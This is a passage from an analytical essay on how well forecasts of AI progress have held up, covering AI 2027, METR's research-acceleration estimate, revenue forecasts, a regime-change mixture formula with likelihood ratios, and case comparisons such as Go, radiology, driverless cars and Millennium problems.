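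Their main new evidence was METR's report on the doubled pace of progress at Anthropic, in which METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. On a logarithmic scale, that is a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7, which is the figure they use. They put this five months ahead of the scenario, and their most aggressive August forecast had given it less than a 4 percent chance. The measure furthest behind in February was now the furthest ahead of expectations. But at the low end of METR's range, the same calculation gives AI's contribution as a factor of only about 1.2.

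Listing *AI 2027* with the forecasts that came too early would therefore be premature. Its 2025 predictions were too fast on average, but its central claim was that AI would speed up AI research, and the latest evidence on that favours the scenario. That evidence comes mainly from one company, as Hinton's came from one kind of task, and people at that company still do the parts of research that AI does badly. However, a company can automate its own research without a licence, an insurer or a city permit.

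### Were the early calls mostly about use?

The table compares these cases with AI Digest's 2025 survey, whose one-year benchmark forecasts were mostly accurate.

| Forecast | Capability | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Radiology, 2016 | Partly right | Far too early |
| Driverless cars, 2015–2019 | Up to several years too early | Far too early |
| *AI 2027*, graded in February 2026 | Mixed, somewhat too early overall | Revenue slightly too low |
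| AI Digest survey, 2025 | Mostly right, some too low | Revenue far too low |

The forecasts in the first two rows fit the idea that insiders are better at forecasting capability than use. But these forecasts are famous because they failed, so they can't show how often such forecasts fail. The State of AI Report, an annual review that grades its own predictions, provides a less selected sample. With half credit for partial successes, its predictions about industry, including adoption and company behaviour, scored 75 percent, and its predictions about research scored 63 percent. The difference could easily be chance, since there were only ten industry predictions and sixteen research predictions, but it doesn't support the idea that forecasts of use are generally worse. The report also finds that its misses were more often wrong about timing than about direction.

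Revenue is the clearest counterexample, because customers pay for AI when they use it or expect to. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that they had passed $100 billion by July. *AI 2027* projected that the largest AI company would earn $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Use at work also grew faster than most forecasters expected, with AI assisting with 5.7 percent of work tasks by the end of 2025 rather than 4 percent.

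The revenue forecast in AI Digest's survey was too low by almost half, partly because it started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion. Epoch AI calculates that the correct figure was about $6.4 billion and that many respondents expected revenue to double or triple. Tripling the correct figure would have given $19.2 billion, still far below the actual $30.4 billion. Most of the error came from underestimating growth, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

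Forecasts of use therefore failed in both directions, seemingly because they concerned different kinds of use. A programmer can pay for an AI model, use it for one task and check the result. A hospital that wants to replace its radiologists, or a taxi company its drivers, has to hand over the whole job, including the rare situations, and needs a regulator and an insurer to agree. The forecasts that came too early were about replacing people, while revenue can grow quickly when AI only assists them. This explanation comes after the fact and rests on a handful of cases, but it fits radiology particularly well, since AI tools spread widely there while the number of radiologists grew.

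AI can also earn high revenue while still facing serious obstacles. In a discussion of *AI 2027* on the blog Second Thoughts, Kokotajlo argued that revenue is fairly direct evidence of what AI can do in the real world. The blog's author agreed that the figures were extraordinary for such a young technology, but thought them very low for models as capable as the benchmark scores implied. Both can be right, because Kokotajlo was comparing revenue with earlier forecasts, while the blog's author was comparing it with what the models could earn if businesses used them fully.

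Annualised revenue of $100 billion is only roughly 0.3 percent of US yearly output, so it can grow several-fold without much visible effect on national statistics. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effects on output or employment by late 2026, and he judges there have been none.

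## How much weight evidence from inside a field should get

In 2015 there were impressive prototypes of both Go programs and driverless cars. Trusting the prototypes would have improved a forecast about Go but made a forecast about cars much worse. Forecasters can use probability theory to combine evidence from a prototype with the historical rate, which also helps identify the mistake people made in each case.

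### Mixing two forecasts

Let $p$ be the chance that the regime has changed. The chance of the event is then

$$P = (1-p)\,f_{\text{old}} + p\,f_{\text{new}}$$

Here $f_{\text{old}}$ is the chance of the event if the old trend continues, and $f_{\text{new}}$ is its chance if the regime has changed. Suppose these are 5 percent and 60 percent, and the forecaster puts $p$, the chance that the regime has changed, at 5 percent. The overall chance of the event is then 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 8 percent.

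*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) applies a formula of the same form to catastrophes. If a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion, that figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. If the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening when it is flawed, the overall probability is just over one in a million. That is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

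The same reasoning sets a minimum probability for forecasts of AI. If the chance of a regime change ($p$) is 5 percent and the chance of the event under the new regime ($f_{\text{new}}$) is 60 percent, the total cannot fall below 3 percent, however unlikely the event looks on the old trend. In 2022, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of winning an Olympiad gold medal by July 2025. To justify that forecast, they had to be very confident that the regime would not change, or that even a new regime would not bring the medal so soon.

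To update $p$ on evidence from inside the field, the forecaster converts it to odds and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio. A $p$ of 5 percent means odds of 1 to 19. Evidence 20 times as likely under a new regime as under the old one changes the odds to 20 to 19, which makes $p$ 51 percent and the total 33 percent.

| Likelihood ratio | Chance of a new regime | Chance of the event |
|---|---|---|
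| 1 (no information) | 5% | 8% |
| 2 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 21% | 16% |
| 20 | 51% | 33% |
| 100 | 84% | 51% |

A company's announcement of a breakthrough is weak evidence if the company would probably have announced one even without a real breakthrough. If it would make the announcement 80 percent of the time after a real breakthrough and 60 percent of the time without one, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.3, and the total probability rises from about 8 to 9 percent.

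Two earlier forecasts illustrate larger ratios. Dan Mayland took Demis Hassabis's remark about a Millennium problem seriously and gave 40 percent for 2030, while the median expert gave 20 percent. If he otherwise agreed with the panel, he gave the remark a likelihood ratio of about 2.7. When DeepMind revealed that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, Metaculus users went from 30 to 90 percent on whether a program would beat a professional in 2016, a ratio of 21. So a ratio of 20 is roughly what forecasters gave to news of an actual 5–0 win, and they will rarely have evidence that strong before the event.

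Several weak signs can together provide strong evidence, but only if they are independent. Three independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 27, which raises the total to 37 percent. If a prototype, a hiring spree and an optimistic executive all reflect the same investment, they may be worth little more than one sign, and one sign with a ratio of 3 raises the total only to 12.5 percent.

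Assigning probabilities to two trends can give a different forecast from averaging their growth rates. In November 2025, METR's figures implied a time horizon a year later of 17 hours on the old trend, 43 hours on the new one, and 27 hours at a growth rate halfway between them. A forecaster who used the halfway rate would have thought the time horizon unlikely to reach 35 hours, while one who gave each trend even odds would have put the chance at about 50 percent.

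Ord and colleagues point out that doubt about an argument also lowers forecasts that are close to certainty. Suppose Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 argument implied a 98 percent chance that AI would replace radiologists within ten years. If there was a 30 percent chance that the argument had missed something important, and replacement had a 5 percent chance in that case, the overall chance was 70 percent. That was still far too high, because Hinton's main error was in $f_{\text{new}}$. He was right that neural networks had changed how well machines read images, but wrong about what this would do to radiologists' jobs. Even with $p$ at 90 percent, the overall chance stays near 5 percent if replacement has only a 5 percent chance under the new regime.

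Carmakers gave too much weight to evidence from inside their field. Their engineers knew that driverless cars had become possible and expected this to lead to a large service within a few years. By contrast, many of the experts who made forecasts about the Millennium problems seem to have given too little weight to the chance that AI had already changed how quickly such problems are solved.

### The misses and the early calls

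The table gives a structural forecast for each case, with the experts' forecast where it was very different.

| Case | Structural forecast | Outcome | Kind of error | Signs beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Top professional beaten in about 2017 from the curve, 2024 as usually quoted | 2016 | New entrant, then a faster rate | Networks that predicted experts' moves, DeepMind's staff and money |
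| Protein folding | Score of about 85 by 2022 | 87 in 2020 | New entrant | DeepMind's win in 2018 |
| Biological anchors | Median of about 2050 | Undecided, but effective compute grew three times as fast per year | Parameter error | Faster gains in language models |
| MATH benchmark | 12.7% by mid-2022 (forecasters) | 50.3% | Partly scale, partly one new model | Fast gains on other new tests |
| FrontierMath | 78% by the end of 2026 from an older test's rate, 75% by 2030 from experts | 94% by September 2026 | Experts expected a slowdown | Reasoning models |
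| Time horizon | Doubling every seven months | About every four | Regime shift | Training on checkable tasks |
| Millennium problems | 9% for any solution by the end of 2027 | Two solved in autumn 2026 | Regime shift | Hassabis's remark, Olympiad gold |
| Radiologists | Slow change in their number | 10% more in ten years | Hinton's, not the structural forecast's | Programs that labelled images well |
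| Driverless cars (General Motors) | Launch between 2021 and 2026 | 2022, withdrawn in 2023 | The company's, not the structural forecast's | Working prototypes |

In several of the misses, forecasters could have done much better without any inside information. The Go curve gave a date only about a year too late, and the "ten years" that people quoted came from misreading it. Applying the rate from an older maths test to FrontierMath would have given a far more accurate forecast than the experts gave. The base rate compared with an insider's judgement should therefore come from the best available structural forecast, which may be quite different from the one people usually quote.

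Evidence from inside the field seems to have mattered most for reasoning models, the Millennium problems and the 2020 protein contest. Curves fitted to past results did not account for a new training method or for what one particular team would do with two more years.

### Which signs told the two groups apart?

A warning sign is useful only if it appears more often before real jumps than before false alarms. The next table shows whether five possible signs were present in four cases where progress beat most forecasts and two where insiders expected too much.

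| Sign | Go | Proteins | FrontierMath | Millennium problems | Radiology | Driverless cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype improving fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Large new team | Yes | About ten people | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Answers a program can check | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |
| Smooth underlying measure | Yes | Until 2018 | Yes | Lesser problems solved | For single tasks | Unclear |
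| Insiders' stated odds | Divided | Too low | Too low | Divided | Hinton's far too high | Companies' far too high |

A fast-improving prototype preceded all six, so its presence doesn't distinguish between them. Whether the prototype can keep improving matters more. In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans compares two early flying machines. The Wright brothers' plane flew 200 metres, and the Bell Rocket Belt, a rocket pack worn on the back, flew for 21 seconds. Both were impractical toys, but nothing prevented the plane from getting much better, and Louis Blériot crossed the English Channel six years later. The Rocket Belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so a half-hour flight would have needed nearly two tonnes.

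Evans's test is helpful, but driverless cars would have passed it. They had a path to improvement, which Waymo has followed, but it was slow because it required millions of miles of driving and the consent of regulators. A forecaster has to ask how long each step will take as well as whether another step is possible.

Large new teams have also preceded failures. Google, Ford and General Motors all invested heavily in driverless cars, while DeepMind won its first protein contest with about ten researchers. A team's size is weak evidence of a coming jump unless more people and computers can solve the particular problem holding the field back.

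Go, protein structure prediction and formal proof differ most clearly from driving and radiology in that a program can check the results. It can determine who won a game, how close a predicted protein structure is to the real one, or whether a proof is valid. An AI system can therefore practise on an enormous number of attempts, as AlphaGo did when it played itself. Nobody can check as easily whether a car will handle every construction zone or whether a hospital can do without its radiologists.

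But automatic checking is a poor guide to whether a new regime has begun. Anyone could check the result of a Go game throughout the three decades in which programs gained about a stone a year, and the protein contest had an objective score during the ten years when scores stayed flat. Automatic checking is better evidence about how fast progress will be under a new regime, so in the formula it should mostly raise $f_{\text{new}}$, while a prototype with a new method should mostly raise $p$.

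A smooth underlying measure can prevent a scale error, as it would have on FrontierMath. But it can also stop being informative just when a jump occurs. The accuracy of contact predictions barely rose between 2018 and 2020, even though AlphaFold 2 predicted protein structures far better in 2020 than earlier systems had. In radiology, steady gains at reading images were little help in predicting how well AI would do the rest of the job.

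Insiders' stated odds were too high in some cases and too low in others, partly because different insiders know different things, as Hinton and the hospital radiologists did. A good record in one area also may not carry over to another. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews *What 2026 Looks Like*, a scenario Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in 2021. The scenario's technical predictions, such as chatbots developing into agents, mostly held up, but its political and cultural ones mostly did not.

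Insiders' forecasts are also easier to weigh when they state their odds as numbers. *Failures in technology forecasting?*, a reply to claims by Toby Ord and Eliezer Yudkowsky, discusses how the physicist Enrico Fermi called a nuclear chain reaction a "remote possibility" a few years before he oversaw one. Fermi apparently meant about 10 percent. Most people would take the phrase to mean much less, so they would have given his evidence the wrong weight even if his estimate was reasonable.

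#### How much can six cases show?

Laplace's rule, which Davidson used for AGI, gives a cautious way to turn these counts into likelihood ratios. Fully checkable answers preceded all four underestimates and neither of the two early calls. The rule converts these counts to 5/6 and 1/4, a ratio of 3.3. For a fast-improving prototype, it gives 5/6 and 3/4, a ratio of 1.1. The best of the five signs would raise the forecast in the worked example from 8 to only 13 percent.

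Even 3.3 is probably too high, because people choose which cases to study after seeing how they ended. Suppose fast-improving prototypes appear in all 10 fields where the regime changes and in 40 of the 190 where it does not. The true likelihood ratio is 4.75. Someone who hears only about the 10 successes and two famous failures will find such prototypes in all 12 cases and conclude that they are useless as a sign. If different cases were forgotten, the same selection could make a worthless sign look excellent.

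*Failures in technology forecasting?* makes a similar objection to Ord and Yudkowsky, who based their claim that experts miss new technologies on four well-known cases from the whole history of such predictions. In the comments, Kokotajlo replied that even cherry-picked cases are informative if they come from a small enough set. If nuclear weapons and aeroplanes are among the 100 most important technologies, then at least 2 percent of them surprised nearly everyone. This is a good argument for not setting $p$ at zero, but it doesn't help a forecaster decide which field will be next.

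Psychologists have studied a version of this problem by comparing human judges with statistical formulas. A formula might predict that someone will go to the cinema tonight because they usually do, but a judge who knows that the person has just broken a leg can beat the formula. However, CogSci Summaries, a site with digests of research papers, reports that Dawes and colleagues found judges are more accurate overall when they follow the formula, because clinicians left to themselves "apparently identify too many 'exceptions'".

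Suppose a formula predicts that 100 regular filmgoers will go out tonight, but three stay at home with broken legs, so the formula makes three mistakes. A judge who spots all three but wrongly decides that ten others will stay at home makes ten mistakes. Similarly, AI forecasters who treat every new model as a break from the trend can do worse than a simple trend. The digest notes that human judgement may still be preferable when errors have serious consequences.

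Forecasters can guard against hindsight by writing down in advance what would count as an exception. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers to governments. Their examples include AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks on its own, and AI that largely automates more than half of AI research. Either would require revising the assumptions behind forecasts that put AGI far in the future. A forecaster could also assign a likelihood ratio to each trigger before it happens.

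### Erdil's argument for first principles

In *What AI can currently do is not the story* (2025), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, argues that extrapolation is often more reliable for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level. For tasks it cannot do, or does very badly, he recommends reasoning from first principles, based on how much computation and data the human brain needs and how easily an AI system can get feedback. He expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, so he thinks forecasters who only extrapolate will greatly underestimate its effects.

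His evidence is a series of forecasts that treated future AI as a better version of current AI. In an influential 2013 economics paper, Frey and Osborne wrote that computers could do a task only if a programmer could specify rules for every contingency, but neural networks soon made this untrue. Later writers described AI as "prediction machines" just before it began to generate text and images. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of important AI abilities left out programming, mathematics, reading comprehension and image generation.

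Erdil also criticises a 2024 estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI would add about 0.7 percent to economic output over ten years. Acemoglu took the 20 percent of work then exposed to language models, assumed that automating 23 percent of it would be worthwhile, and estimated a cost saving of about 15 percent on those tasks. Erdil calculates that this amounts to a 17.6 percent productivity gain on 4.6 percent of tasks, or 0.8 percent overall. He thinks the estimate is reasonable for slightly better language models but not for whatever exists ten years later.

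For tasks AI cannot do, Erdil first points to the brain as proof that they are possible. AI developers can already afford as much computation as a brain performs in thirty years and can supply as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, at least for most tasks. But they lack an algorithm as good as the brain's.

He puts an upper limit of $10^{45}$ operations on the search for that algorithm, since evolution found it with less. Researchers had spent somewhere between $10^{26}$ and $10^{30}$ by 2025. If each further tenfold increase is equally likely to be the one that succeeds, and total computation grows a thousandfold by 2030, the chance of success by then is at most

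$$\frac{3}{45-30} = 0.20$$

Erdil halves this figure to 10 percent in case the model is wrong. He then says the true figure should be significantly higher, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computation.

The cases partly support his distinction. Extrapolation did fairly well for Go and protein folding, where programs were already competent, and for FrontierMath once models could solve a fifth of the problems. It did badly on the ARC-AGI puzzles, where scores stayed near zero for four years before o3 solved most of them. The historical rate of solving Millennium problems was also a poor basis for forecasting, and AI had solved none of those.

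Erdil also expects AI to master scientific reasoning before physical skills, because evolution had much longer to refine human perception and movement. AI solved two Millennium problems while driverless cars still had trouble with construction zones. This fits his prediction, although the slow spread of driverless cars also reflects regulation and the cost of building a fleet.

But forecasts from first principles still depend on extrapolation. Cotra's biological anchors also started from the brain, and her forecast was probably too late because she underestimated how fast algorithms improve. Erdil's 20 percent estimate likewise depends on a forecast of how much computation researchers will use by 2030. It also depends heavily on the upper limit for the search, and rises to 30 percent if that limit is $10^{40}$ operations.

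The test itself can also create an apparent boundary between the two kinds of task, as with the early scores of zero on LiveCodeBench Pro's small set of hard problems. In such cases, a more sensitive measure may show steady progress that a forecaster can extrapolate.

Erdil's method does not always lead to early dates. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* notes that Erdil has publicly argued that AGI is decades away. It says he and Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, differ mainly over how much benchmark scores reveal about progress toward AGI. So two people can expect similar benchmark results and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. The brain is useful evidence that a task is possible, which should raise $f_{\text{new}}$ above what a flat curve suggests, but it is weak evidence about the year in which AI will manage the task.

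### Superforecasters, experts and company leaders

If one group of forecasters had been reliably more accurate than the others, outsiders could follow that group without judging the evidence themselves. Todd ranks the groups on their forecasts for the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. He suggests that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

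In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7 percent to the actual outcomes of the four AI benchmark questions, while specialists gave 24.6 percent. But across all the short-run questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no difference in accuracy between the two groups. Taking the median of many forecasts helped far more, improving accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual participants. The institute also found no link between accuracy on the short-run questions and any particular view of the long-run risks, so the people who forecast benchmarks best are not necessarily the best at judging those risks.

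Forecasters within each group also disagree, which limits what a ranking of the groups can show. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert predicted 33 percent on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030, but the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted at least 60 percent. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts accounts for about half of the variation in their panel's forecasts. Sempere adds that it matters which skilled forecasters are chosen. His own group, Samotsvety, expected more from AI than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did.

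How accurate company leaders appear depends on how their predictions are scored. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is AI Forecast Ledger's record of prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted only one as correct, the Olympiad gold medal. The four misses include Hinton's prediction about radiologists, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90 percent of code. The site counts a prediction as a miss if it has not come true by its deadline, whereas Todd gives credit for one that comes true a year late. *2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong discussion, includes the more lenient view that Amodei was probably wrong but the true figure might be quite high.

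Neither sample is random. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably more extreme than average. Todd chose which forecasts to discuss and graded himself. His questions also overlap, because better models raise maths scores, coding scores and revenue together. Someone who always predicted fast progress would have ranked near the top for those 18 months without knowing anything about AI, but would have done badly on driverless cars between 2015 and 2020.

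Over a longer period, experts look less biased. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked a 2016 survey of 352 AI experts against what had happened by 2023. Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six. Only one outcome fell outside the experts' 90 percent ranges, and in that case they were too optimistic about AI beating people at the video game *Angry Birds*. Experts may therefore have underestimated AI mainly in the years since 2021, when progress was unusually fast.

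In mathematics, no one's general record helped much. Todd says that Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was one of the few people to foresee the results, in July 2025. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy". Todd himself was doubtful because he expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. That was reasonable evidence from inside the field, and it led him to a forecast of 7 percent.

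AI forecasters have the same trouble as people with sudden jumps in capability. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions. But in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. Some experts he mentions don't think this is a problem.

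We can work backwards from that 5 percent to $p$, the chance of a new regime, using the mixture rule. At one solution every 25 years, the chance of a solution in six months is 2 percent. If a new regime would have raised that to 30 percent, a total of 5 percent means that $p$ was about 11 percent. By then AI had won Olympiad gold and disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The worked example started with a 5 percent chance of a new regime, and raising that to 11 percent implies a likelihood ratio of only about 2.3 for those results together. Mayland had given a higher ratio to a single remark by Hassabis a year earlier.
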